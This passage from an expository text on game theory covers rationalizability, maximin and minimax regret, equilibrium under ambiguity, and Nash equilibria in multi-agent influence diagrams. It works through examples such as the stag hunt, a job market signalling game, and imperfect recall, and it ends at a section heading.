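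Bernheim argued that the choices of agents who don't communicate can't affect each other, so it makes no sense to treat them as correlated. But *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo 1995) repeats a reply by Robert Aumann that Cara may treat the others' choices as correlated because she knows the others have something in common, such as all being professors of economics. If conjectures may include such correlations, rationalizability and iterated deletion coincide for any number of players.

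The drawback of rationalizability is its imprecision. In the stag hunt it excludes neither action, since each fits beliefs that are consistent at every level. Ann may hold beliefs that support stag while Ben holds beliefs that support hare. She then gets 0, although both are rational and both know that they are.

One of the firm's rationalizable rules in the job market game is to reject graduates and hire everyone else. A firm that is certain nobody goes to university has no reason to avoid this rule, since it expects never to meet a graduate. Once "go only if lazy" is eliminated, though, hiring everyone weakly dominates this rule, meaning that hiring everyone is never worse and sometimes better. As Asheim and Dufwenberg note, a rationalizable strategy can be weakly dominated. Bernheim gives an extreme example that he credits to Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive integer, and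 whoever names the lower one wins 1 from the other. The only sensible choice is 1, but a player can justify naming 50 by expecting the opponent to name 51, which the opponent can justify by expecting 52, and so on for ever. In Bernheim's view this is not strictly irrational, but it requires an implausible certainty about the other player.

Bernheim admitted that having so many rationalizable strategies is a severe problem for prediction, but he denied that rationality requires agents to play a Nash equilibrium. In one of his examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. Other strategies are also rationalizable, and two players who use only these and outguess each other equally often get 3.5 each on average.

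### Maximin and zero-sum games

An agent that finds several strategies rationalizable still has to choose one. A maximin strategy is one whose worst case is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\sigma_i}\; \min_{\sigma_{-i}}\; EU_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

In the stag hunt, hunting stag may bring 0 and hunting hare always brings 3, so a maximin player hunts hare. In the job market game, the worker can guarantee itself at least 0 by never going to university, and the firm can guarantee itself at least 1/2 by hiring everyone. If both do so, the worker gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. An agent's actual payoff may therefore be far from its maximin value, which is only the amount it can be sure of.

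In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. The game is zero-sum, meaning the two payoffs always add up to 0. Whichever side Ann picks, she may lose 1. If she shows heads with probability $h$, she expects $2h - 1$ when Ben shows heads and $1 - 2h$ when he shows tails. The smaller of these numbers is largest at $h = 1/2$, where both are 0. Ben can likewise keep her expected payoff at 0 by showing heads with probability $1/2$.

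John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies. If $u$ is Ann's expected payoff, then

$$\max_{\sigma_A} \min_{\sigma_B} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_B) \;=\; \min_{\sigma_B} \max_{\sigma_A} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_B) \;=\; v$$

This is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the value of the game. Ann can secure $v$ without any belief about Ben, and she can't expect more than $v$ if Ben protects himself equally well.

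Two maximin strategies form a Nash equilibrium in such a game, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. To see why, let $(\sigma_A, \sigma_B)$ and $(\tau_A, \tau_B)$ both be equilibria. Then

$$u(\sigma_A, \sigma_B) \;\ge\; u(\tau_A, \sigma_B) \;\ge\; u(\tau_A, \tau_B)$$

The first inequality holds because $\sigma_A$ is a best response to $\sigma_B$. The second holds because $\tau_B$ is Ben's best response to $\tau_A$, and Ben wants $u$ to be small. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequalities, so all these payoffs are equal. The strategies are also interchangeable. If Ann plays her strategy from one equilibrium and Ben plays his from the other, the result is again an equilibrium, so they don't have to agree on which one to play.

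None of this carries over to games in general. In the stag hunt, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but each player gets 4 in the first and 3 in the second. If Ann follows one equilibrium and Ben the other, one of them hunts stag alone and gets 0. If both play maximin, they both hunt hare and get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both hunted stag.

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may also lack a guarantee. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, discuss a lopsided version of matching pennies:

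| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Row plays b** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 75 by playing a with probability 1/8. In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player chooses b with probability 7/8. The row player again expects 75, but would expect only 60 if the column player always chose b. In experiments by Goeree and Holt, the column players chose b 86% of the time, close to the equilibrium, while the row players chose a 96% of the time. Against opponents who choose b 86% of the time, a is worth about 79 and b about 74, so the row players did better than they would have by playing a with probability 1/8 or tossing a coin.

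In a zero-sum game, the worst outcome for Ann is the one Ben wants, so planning for the worst takes his reasons into account. In other games, planning for the worst can mean ignoring the other agent's reasons. In the game of deterrence, a maximin adversary never attacks, because the deterrer might retaliate and both sides would then lose 1000. Yet a deterrer who had been attacked would lose 999 more by retaliating than by backing down.

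Two cautious agents can also end up in a deadlock. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, describe a father and daughter waiting to cross a road as a self-driving car approaches. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. A collision at full speed means a loss of 50 for the car and 100 for the family. If both sides play maximin, the car stops and the family waits.

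### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, discussing decisions by a single agent, suggested looking at missed opportunities instead of bad outcomes. An agent's regret is the difference between the most it could have got, given what the others did, and what it actually got. The minimax regret rule is to choose the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. For Ann in the stag hunt, the regrets are:

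| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Among pure strategies, the rule again selects hare. If Ann may randomise, she can lower her largest regret to 3/4 by hunting stag with probability 1/4. But if Ben does the same, each of them expects only 2.5, less than they would get by hunting hare.

Minimax regret can distinguish between actions that have the same worst case. In an example from Halpern and Pass, two players get $k$ each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ, where $k$ is greater than 1. Either action yields 0 in the worst case. The largest regret is 1 for a and $k$ for b, so both players choose a.

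Halpern and Pass apply the rule repeatedly, deleting every strategy that doesn't minimise regret and recalculating regret in the smaller game until no more strategies can be deleted. Their main example is the traveller's dilemma. An airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum from \$2 to \$100. If the travellers name the same sum, both receive it. Otherwise, the traveller who named the lower sum receives that sum plus \$2, and the other receives the lower sum minus \$2.

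Whatever a traveller expects, some lower request is better than 100. Once nobody asks for 100, the same is true of 99, and so on down, so the only rationalizable request is 2. Minimizing regret leads to a much higher request. A traveller who asks for 2 when the other asks for 100 gets 4 but could have had 101 by asking for 99, a regret of 97. Requests from 96 to 100 never lead to a regret above 3, and all lower requests can. If both travellers stay within this range, the largest possible regret is 2 for 97 and still 3 for the other four requests, so only 97 remains.

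Experts don't follow the standard theory either. Becker, Carter and Naeve asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for this game. Of the 45 who named a single sum, 33 asked for at least \$95 and only 3 asked for \$2. The most successful request was \$97, which earned \$85.09 on average against all the entries, while \$2 earned \$3.92. These results strongly support 97 as advice, but they are weaker support for the idea that people choose it by minimising regret. Halpern and Pass show that a traveller can reduce the largest regret to slightly below 3 by randomising, but they couldn't easily work out the best mixture, and they doubt that people use it.

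If both travellers reason as Halpern and Pass propose, both ask for 97, and each could gain by deviating, since asking for 96 when the other asks for 97 brings 98 instead of 97. Halpern and Pass accept this. In their account, an agent cares first about doing reasonably well whatever the others do, and uses assumptions about the others' reasoning only to choose among the strategies that remain.

That order of priorities can be costly. In another of their examples, one player chooses between a and b, and b always gives this player 1 instead of 0. The opponent's payoffs are:

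| | Opponent chooses x | Opponent chooses y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses a** | 100 | 0 |
| **Player chooses b** | 0 | 1 |

The opponent's largest regret is 1 for x and 100 for y, so an opponent who minimises the largest regret chooses x. But the regret of 100 arises only if the player makes a strictly dominated choice. Against a rational player, the opponent gets 0 from x and would have got 1 from y.

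Repeating the rule can leave the players worse off. Halpern and Pass describe a game with 20 actions in which two players who both choose action $k$ get $2^k$ each. A player whose action is exactly one step higher than the other's suffers a large loss. The highest action has the largest regret and drops out first, then the next highest, and so on until only action 1 is left. The players then get 2 each, although they would have got more than a million each if both had chosen action 20.

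### Equilibrium under ambiguity

Maximin and minimax regret treat an agent as if it knew nothing about the others. Usually it knows something, even if that isn't enough to assign precise probabilities to their actions. Economists call this ambiguity.

The classic illustration is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes a version in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had a probability below 1/3, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black had a probability above 1/3. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Klibanoff's *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* reports that in many studies people gave up around 10–20% of expected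 value to avoid ambiguity.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such an agent has a set $C$ of probability distributions and maximises

$$\min_{p \in C} EU_p(A)$$

This is ordinary expected utility if $C$ contains a single distribution, and maximin if $C$ contains all of them. Suppose Ann thinks the probability that Ben hunts stag is between 0.7 and 0.9. Stag is then worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to her, so she hunts hare.

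Schmeidler instead uses non-additive beliefs, which are weights that need not add up to 1. Ann might give weight 0.7 to Ben hunting stag and 0.1 to Ben hunting hare. The calculation assigns the missing 0.2 to whichever case is worse for her, so hunting stag is again worth 2.8 to her.

These models describe how an agent acts on an imprecise belief, but an equilibrium concept is needed to specify which beliefs are reasonable. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, proposed one for two players with non-additive beliefs. In Lo's restatement, an agent's set of distributions over the other player's strategies must include one that gives probability 1 to the other player's best responses. The other distributions in the set can be almost anything, so an agent may expect the other player to choose a best response and still allow that it might not.

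Dow and Werlang proved that such an equilibrium exists for any degree of aversion to uncertainty. In the stag hunt, though, a large degree of aversion leaves hunting hare as the only choice. If Ann's lowest and highest probabilities for Ben hunting stag are more than 1/4 apart, the lowest must be below 3/4, and she hunts hare. If Ben's probabilities for Ann hunting stag are as far apart, he hunts hare too, and each gets 3 instead of the 4 they would get by both hunting stag.

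Dow and Werlang also showed that agents may play maximin strategies that are not rationalizable. For example, suppose Ann has a green light while Ben approaches a red one. Driving on is worth 2 to her if he stops and −10 if he doesn't, and waiting is worth 1. Stopping strictly dominates driving on for Ben, so Ann's only rationalizable choice is to drive on. But if she allows for a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ that he won't stop, driving on is worth $2 - 12\varepsilon$ in the worst case, so she waits if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/12.

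Lo objected that Dow and Werlang's definition doesn't require the agents to know anything about each other's rationality. In any two-player game, it allows both agents to be completely ignorant and consider every distribution possible. It therefore treats a game much like a gamble against nature, even though in a game the other agent's payoffs are evidence about what it will do. Lo made the same objection to Klibanoff's concept.

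In Lo's own concept, every strategy that an agent considers possible for another must be a best response given that other agent's own set of distributions. Ann can therefore have no doubts at the traffic light, and there is no ambiguity in any game that can be solved by iterated deletion. Because the concept is this strict, ambiguity explains less of the agents' behavior. Lo proved that in two-player games, every equilibrium of this kind contains a Nash equilibrium that accounts for the same choices and gives each agent at least as much expected utility.

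With more agents, or with a chance event that nobody can assign a probability to, ambiguity can help the agents. Lo modifies the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would like mutual cooperation but each gains by defecting. To illustrate with numbers, suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate. A player who defects alone gets 10 or 0 depending on a chance event, and the outcome that would give one player 10 would give the other 0. If both think the event's probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case expected payoff from defecting alone is 3, so neither wants to defect. If they agreed on a single probability, at least one of them would expect 5 or more from defecting, and cooperation would break down.

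In *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Normal Form Games*, Rothe defends the looser kind of belief, arguing that a player whose opponent may not be rational faces genuine uncertainty, which non-additive beliefs describe best. Lo's requirement suits a theory of how rational agents treat each other when they are sure of each other's rationality, but a driver at a real junction, who lacks that assurance, would be unwise to adopt it.

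Looser beliefs make it harder to predict what agents will do. In *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) let agents give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. In one example, two people want to meet but can't communicate. Meeting at the cinema is worth 2 to each, meeting at a restaurant is worth 1, and staying at home is worth 0. Being alone is worth −4 at the cinema and −1 at the restaurant. If both give more than 2/3 of the weight to the worst case, then as ambiguity about the other's destination grows, meeting at the cinema stops being an equilibrium, and later so does meeting at the restaurant. If both are optimists, staying at home stops being an equilibrium instead, and with enough ambiguity the only equilibrium is meeting at the cinema. Each of the nine combinations of actions is an equilibrium for some amounts of ambiguity and optimism,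 so a theorist who can't measure those amounts independently can explain any outcome after the fact.

*Equilibrium for max-plus payoff* (2026) proves that two kinds of equilibrium with non-additive beliefs exist, but how the two are related in general is still an open problem. Formenti considers agents who play repeatedly, see only part of what their opponents do, and suspect that none of the distributions in their set is right. He finds that some mixed-strategy Nash equilibria would not last among such agents.

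Lanzetti and colleagues do not have to specify the set in advance. In their strategically robust equilibrium, each agent prepares for the worst among all behaviours within a certain distance of what the others actually do. If the distance is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if it is very large, every agent plays maximin. At a suitable intermediate distance, the car slows down and the family waits, which is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of maximin strategies. The car gets through with less risk than at full speed, and the deadlock disappears. In their experiments, moderate caution often raised everybody's payoff. But someone still has to choose the distance, and the agents must already know the behaviour from which it is measured.

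## Nash equilibrium as a way to fill in the decision nodes

An agent who prepares for behaviour close to what the others actually do must first know what they actually do. Nash equilibrium answers this for all the agents at once. The theorist proposes a complete strategy profile and checks whether any agent could gain by departing from it alone. Formally, a strategy profile $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if

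$$EU_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\ge\; EU_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every strategy $\tau_i$ that agent $i$ could use instead. Antoine Augustin Cournot used this idea in 1838 to analyse firms that choose how much to produce. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it for any game with finitely many agents and pure strategies.

The inequality covers departures by one agent at a time. In the stag hunt, both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 3, even though both would gain by switching together. Nash (1951) contrasted this approach with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of coalitions in *Non-Cooperative Games*, where he assumed that participants neither collaborate nor communicate.

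### Testing a profile in the diagram

In a MAID, the check has five steps:

1. Propose a decision rule for every decision node of every agent.
2. Treat each rule as the CPD of its node, so that the decision nodes become chance nodes.
3. Multiply the tables together to get the probabilities in the induced Bayesian network.
4. Use these probabilities to calculate each agent's expected utility.
5. Take each agent in turn, keep the other agents' rules fixed, and recalculate this agent's expected utility for every alternative strategy it has.

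If no agent can do better with an alternative, the profile is an equilibrium. The network is then a full probability model of the game, with a table in every node.

An agent can randomise in infinitely many ways, but only pure strategies need to be checked in the fifth step. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected utilities of pure strategies, so it can't be higher than the highest of those.

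The fifth step must let an agent change all of its rules at once. Suppose an agent sets two switches and gets 2 if both are up, 1 if both are down and 0 otherwise. If both are down, changing only one lowers the payoff to 0, but changing both raises it to 2. As Hammond and colleagues note, optimising each rule separately gives a Nash equilibrium in games where every agent has only one rule, as in the job market game.

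The test can take a very long time when there are many decisions. An agent who makes thirty yes-or-no decisions without observing anything has over a billion pure strategies. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) proves that checking a proposed equilibrium is coNP-complete even in diagrams where expected utilities are easy to calculate. No known algorithm for such problems runs in polynomial time in every case.

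### The equilibria of the job market game

The firm's self-defeating guess that only hard-working people go to university also fails this test. If the firm hires only graduates, the worker expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 from going only if hard-working, but could get 3.5 by always going.

Now suppose that hard-working people go half of the time and lazy ones never do, while the firm hires every graduate and hires applicants without a degree with probability 4/5. Five courses of events have positive probability:

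| Temperament | University? | Firm's decision | Probability | Worker's utility | Firm's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Hire | ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Hire | ½ × ½ × 4/5 = 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Reject | ½ × ½ × 1/5 = 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | No | Hire | ½ × 1 × 4/5 = 0.4 | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Reject | ½ × 1 × 1/5 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

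The worker's expected utility is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the firm's is 0.75 + 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.8 = 0.5. The alternatives for each agent, with the other's rule held fixed, are:

| Worker's strategy | Worker's expected utility | Firm's strategy | Firm's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 3.5 | Hire everyone | 0.5 |
| Never go | 4 | Hire only graduates | 0.5 |
| Go only if hard-working | 4 | Hire only applicants without a degree | −0.5 |
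| Go only if lazy | 3.5 | Reject everyone | −0.5 |

The worker cannot get more than 4 by changing strategy alone, and the firm cannot get more than 0.5, so this profile is an equilibrium. We can now use the network to compute the probability of any event in the game. For instance, the firm hires with probability 0.85, and a worker it has hired is lazy with probability 0.4/0.85 = 8/17.

Hammond and colleagues list this equilibrium along with two families of others:

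| | Hard-working people who go | Lazy people who go | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance of a job without a degree | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody goes** | 0 | 0 | anything | 1 | 5 |
| **Some hard-working people go** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| **Everyone goes** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 or less | 3.5 |

In the first family, an applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2. This is above the firm's threshold of 1/3, so the firm hires. The worker is certain to be hired without a degree, so has no reason to get one. The firm can have any rule for graduates, because none ever apply.

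In the third family, the firm hires all graduates, as before, and its rule for other applicants doesn't affect its expected utility. A lazy worker gets 3 by going to university and $5r_0$ by staying away, where $r_0$ is the chance of a job without a degree, so going is at least as good if $r_0$ is 3/5 or less. A hard-working worker gets 4 by going and would go even if $r_0$ were as high as 4/5.

To see that no other equilibria exist, consider how much a degree raises the chance of a job:

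- If it adds less than 1/5, nobody goes. The firm then hires applicants without a degree for certain, which is the first family.
- If it adds exactly 1/5, lazy people stay away and hard-working people don't mind either way. If none of them went, the firm would hire everyone without a degree, and a degree could add nothing. So some go, every graduate is hard-working, and the firm hires graduates for certain and others with probability 4/5. It will only randomise in this way if an applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability exactly 1/3, which requires half of the hard-working people to go.
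- If it adds between 1/5 and 2/5, only hard-working people go. But then the firm would hire all graduates and nobody else, and a degree would add 1.
- If it adds exactly 2/5, hard-working people go and lazy people don't mind either way. If any lazy people stayed away, the firm would reject everyone without a degree and hire all graduates, and a degree would again add 1. So everyone goes, and $r_0$ is 3/5.
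- If it adds more than 2/5, everyone goes, and $r_0$ is below 3/5.

The firm's expected utility is 1/2 in every equilibrium, no more than it can guarantee by hiring everyone. It would get 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5 if education revealed temperament, but a degree is too cheap to reveal it.

### Why agents who randomise are indifferent

In the equilibrium with randomising, a hard-working worker gets 4 with or without a degree. These payoffs have to be equal because if an agent gives positive probability to two pure strategies and one is worse, the agent can do better by moving the probability from the worse one to the better one. So in an equilibrium, all the pure strategies that an agent uses with positive probability must have the same expected utility, and no unused strategy may have a higher one.

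Each agent's probabilities therefore depend on the other agent's payoffs. The firm's probability of 4/5 makes a hard-working person indifferent about going to university, since $5 \times 4/5 = 5 - 1$. If a job were worth 10 to the worker instead of 5, half of hard-working people would still go to university, but the firm would hire applicants without a degree with probability 9/10. If the firm lost 1 instead of 2 by hiring a lazy person, it would be indifferent about hiring an applicant without a degree when the probability that they were hard-working was 1/5 instead of 1/3. It would still hire such applicants with probability 4/5, but three quarters of hard-working people would go to university.

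The stag hunt also has an equilibrium of this kind. If each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, the other has an expected payoff of 3 from either action. The missing probability $p$ that Ben hunts stag can therefore be 1, 3/4 or 0 in equilibrium.

These equilibria are somewhat odd as advice because the agents are indifferent. A hard-working worker who expects the firm to use 4/5 gets the same expected utility however often she goes to university, so she has no reason to either choose or avoid going half of the time. The equilibrium frequency is one half only because that makes the firm indifferent.

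### Nash's existence proof

In some games, no profile of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, whichever sides Ann and Ben show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. But if both toss fair coins, neither can expect more than 0 by switching to another strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the agents may use mixed strategies.

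Nash's proof is less than a page long. For each profile $\sigma$ of mixed strategies, let $B(\sigma)$ be the set of profiles in which every agent plays a best response to $\sigma$. An equilibrium is a fixed point of $B$, meaning a profile with $\sigma \in B(\sigma)$. Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that a fixed point exists under three conditions. Nash followed a suggestion by David Gale and checked that games satisfy them.

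The first condition is that the set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The set of mixed-strategy profiles is convex because a weighted average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution.

Each set $B(\sigma)$ must also be non-empty and convex. It is non-empty because every agent has finitely many pure strategies, so at least one of them is a best response. It is convex because two best responses to the same opposing strategies have the same expected utility, and so does any mixture of them.

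Finally, if a sequence of profiles approaches $\sigma$, and best responses to these profiles approach $\tau$, then $\tau$ must be a best response to $\sigma$. This holds because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities. If a player could do strictly better than $\tau$ against $\sigma$, that player could also do strictly better than the best responses far enough along the sequence, which is a contradiction.

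Matching pennies has an equilibrium only if the players can randomise. Ann wants the coins to match and Ben wants them to differ. Let $h$ be the probability that Ann shows heads. If $h$ is above 1/2, Ben shows tails, and Ann's best response is tails, so the new $h$ is 0. If $h$ is below 1/2, Ben shows heads and the new $h$ is 1. At exactly 1/2, Ben may do anything, so Ann's best response may be any $h$ from 0 to 1. A graph of the new $h$ against the old one therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal, where the new and old $h$ are equal, at the equilibrium $h = 1/2$. Without mixed strategies there would be no vertical line, and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

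The proof doesn't show where the equilibria are or how many exist. It also requires a finite number of strategies. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, there is no equilibrium, because someone could always gain by naming a higher number. Nash pointed out that, for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's minimax theorem.

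### Agents who forget

Nash's theorem is about mixed strategies, but the tables in a MAID's decision nodes are behavioural strategies. With perfect recall, each mixed strategy can be replaced by a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability. The replacement leaves all expected utilities unchanged and gives no agent a new way to gain, so the behavioural strategies also form an equilibrium.

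Agents who forget may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, as Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, showed with a counterexample. Fox and colleagues give a simple one based on matching pennies. Ben has to submit heads or tails in advance and confirm his choice on the day. If his two moves agree, the usual rules apply. If they differ, he forfeits and pays Ann 1. On the day, Ben has forgotten what he submitted. Ann's winnings are:

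| | Ben: heads, heads | Ben: heads, tails | Ben: tails, heads | Ben: tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Ann shows tails** | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A behavioural strategy for Ben consists of the probability $p$ of heads in advance and the probability $q$ of heads on the day. Suppose first that Ann shows one side for certain. Ben's best response is to choose the other side both times, but then Ann would do better to switch. So in an equilibrium Ann would have to randomise, and therefore be indifferent. This requires Ben's two moves to agree on heads as often as on tails:

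$$pq = (1-p)(1-q), \quad\text{which means}\quad q = 1 - p$$

The probability that his moves agree is then $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. He forfeits at least half the time and breaks even on average otherwise, so he expects −1/2 or less. But he could expect at least 0 by choosing both times the side Ann is less likely to show. So he isn't playing a best response, and there is no equilibrium.

Nash's proof fails here because it requires each player's set of best responses to be convex, and Ben's is not. If Ann tosses a fair coin, "heads both times" and "tails both times" are both best responses for Ben, with an expected utility of 0. The behavioural strategy halfway between them, $p = q = 1/2$, gives him −1/2 because he sometimes plays heads once and tails once. His expected utility contains the product $pq$ of two of his own probabilities, whereas with mixed strategies it is always a weighted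 average of the utilities of his pure strategies.

Ben can solve his problem with a mixed strategy in which he tosses one coin at the start and chooses "heads both times" or "tails both times" accordingly. If Ann also tosses a coin, this is an equilibrium and both expect 0. But the mixed strategy doesn't fit into the two tables for Ben's decisions, because it makes his moves depend on each other. Fox and colleagues therefore add a node for the pure strategy that Ben has drawn, with arrows to both of his decisions. In effect, Ben writes his plan on a piece of paper and reads it when he makes each decision. This description suits a team of two people who make one move each and can't talk during the game but could agree on a plan beforehand. It is less convincing for one person who can't keep notes.

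A different problem arises if an agent can't even remember whether it has already made a decision. In Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's example of the absent-minded driver, which Fox and colleagues revisit, a motorway has two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving on past both is worth 1. The driver has only two pure strategies, always exit and never exit, so no mixed strategy is worth more than 1. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 at each junction expects

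$$\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac43$$

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies for games with absent-minded agents. In this equilibrium, no agent could gain by switching to another mixed strategy, but an absent-minded agent might gain by switching to a behavioural one.

### Sufficient recall

Perfect recall is stronger than necessary, because some forgetting is harmless. One decision is strategically relevant to another if its decision rule can change which rule is optimal at the other. Ben's two decisions are relevant to each other, since he should choose heads on the day if he submitted heads, and submit heads if he is going to choose heads on the day. An agent has sufficient recall if relevance between its own decisions never forms a circle like this. Hammond and colleagues point out that Koller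 and Milch's method for solving MAIDs implicitly proves that an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists whenever every agent has sufficient recall.

If Ben could see what he had submitted, the circle would disappear, because confirming his earlier move would be optimal whatever rule he had used to choose it. He could then submit heads with probability 1/2 and confirm, and this strategy would form an equilibrium with Ann's fair coin.

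Hammond and colleagues also give an abstract example of an agent whose recall is sufficient but not perfect. To make it concrete, suppose a commuter sees whether it is raining and decides whether to drive to work. At noon, the commuter remembers having driven but not the weather, and decides whether to eat out. A mixed strategy might be to toss a coin in the morning between these two plans:

- drive only if it rains, and eat out only after driving
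- drive in any weather, and never eat out

Under this strategy, a commuter who drives in the rain eats out half the time, while one who drives in dry weather never does. No behavioural strategy can produce this pattern, because at noon the commuter can't tell the two cases apart. But if the morning's weather has no bearing on how good lunch will be, the commuter loses nothing by forgetting it, and the best rule for lunch doesn't depend on the rule for driving.

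Suppose instead that eating out is pleasant only if it rained in the morning. Having driven is then evidence of rain, and the strength of this evidence depends on the rule for driving. If having the car also affects how pleasant it is to eat out, the rules for driving and for eating out are relevant to each other, and the commuter no longer has sufficient recall.

Fox and colleagues add a condition under which nobody has to randomise at all. They call it sufficient information:

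| Condition | An equilibrium always exists in |
|---|---|
| No circle of relevance among the decisions of all agents (sufficient information) | pure strategies |
| No circle of relevance among any one agent's own decisions (sufficient recall) | behavioural strategies |
| None, as long as the game is finite | mixed strategies |

These conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but a game may have one without them. In the job market game, the worker's rule and the firm's rule are relevant to each other, yet the game has pure-strategy equilibria, such as the one where nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. Fox and colleagues prove that when some agents lack sufficient recall, deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no general algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

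### Where the beliefs come from

In an equilibrium, the agents' beliefs about each other's actions are correct. If half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones go to university, the firm believes this, and it applies Bayes' rule to the network to get its probability of 1/3 for applicants without a degree.

But the firm could not have worked out its beliefs from what it knows. It knows the payoffs and that half of all workers are hard-working, and it may know that the worker is rational. These facts are the same in every equilibrium, yet the proportion of hard-working workers who go to university may be 0, 1/2 or 1. Unlike the walker's probability of rain, the firm's probabilities come from the requirement that everyone's beliefs and strategies be consistent with one another, and several sets of beliefs meet that requirement.

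Consistency also leaves some beliefs open. If everyone goes to university, the firm may believe anything about an applicant without a degree. Yet lazy people go only because the firm might reject such an applicant.

The test also doesn't explain how the agents come to hold matching beliefs. Suppose the worker expects the equilibrium in which nobody needs a degree, and so doesn't get one. The firm expects the equilibrium in which everybody has a degree, and so hires only graduates. Each is following an equilibrium strategy, but the firm turns the worker down whatever their temperament. The worker gets 0 and the firm's expected payoff is −1/2, although any equilibrium would have given the worker at least 3.5 and the firm 1/2.

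## What would lead agents to play an equilibrium

The worker who skips university and the firm that hires only graduates do badly because each is wrong about the other. If all agents are rational and know each other's strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium by definition, but the agents have no obvious way to get this knowledge. A common defence of equilibrium is that Ann plays her part because she expects Ben to play his, and Ben plays his because he expects her to play hers. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, wrote that many people would find this circular argument "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

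### What two agents would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what agents would have to know if they don't know each other's actions. Suppose two agents both know the payoffs, know that both of them are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. (To know something, in this theorem, is to give it probability 1.)

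Any action that Ann thinks Ben might choose must be a best response to his conjecture about her, because she knows that conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational. The same holds for any action that Ben thinks Ann might choose. Each conjecture, read as a mixed strategy, therefore contains only best responses to the other, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, suppose Ann thinks Ben will hunt stag with probability 0.9, and Ben knows this. He can then work out that she will hunt stag. If she knows that he is certain of this, she can work out that he will hunt stag too, so her probability should have been 1. Two hunters can know each other's probabilities only if both are 1, both are 3/4 or both are 0, which are the three equilibria.

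The theorem requires only that both agents know the facts in question (mutual knowledge). Ann doesn't have to know that Ben knows them. Many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had written that equilibrium depends on common knowledge.

However, the theorem is about the agents' conjectures, not their actions. If each hunter's conjecture is 3/4, both are indifferent, so Ann may hunt stag while Ben hunts hare. She then gets 0, although every condition of the theorem holds.

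### Three or more agents

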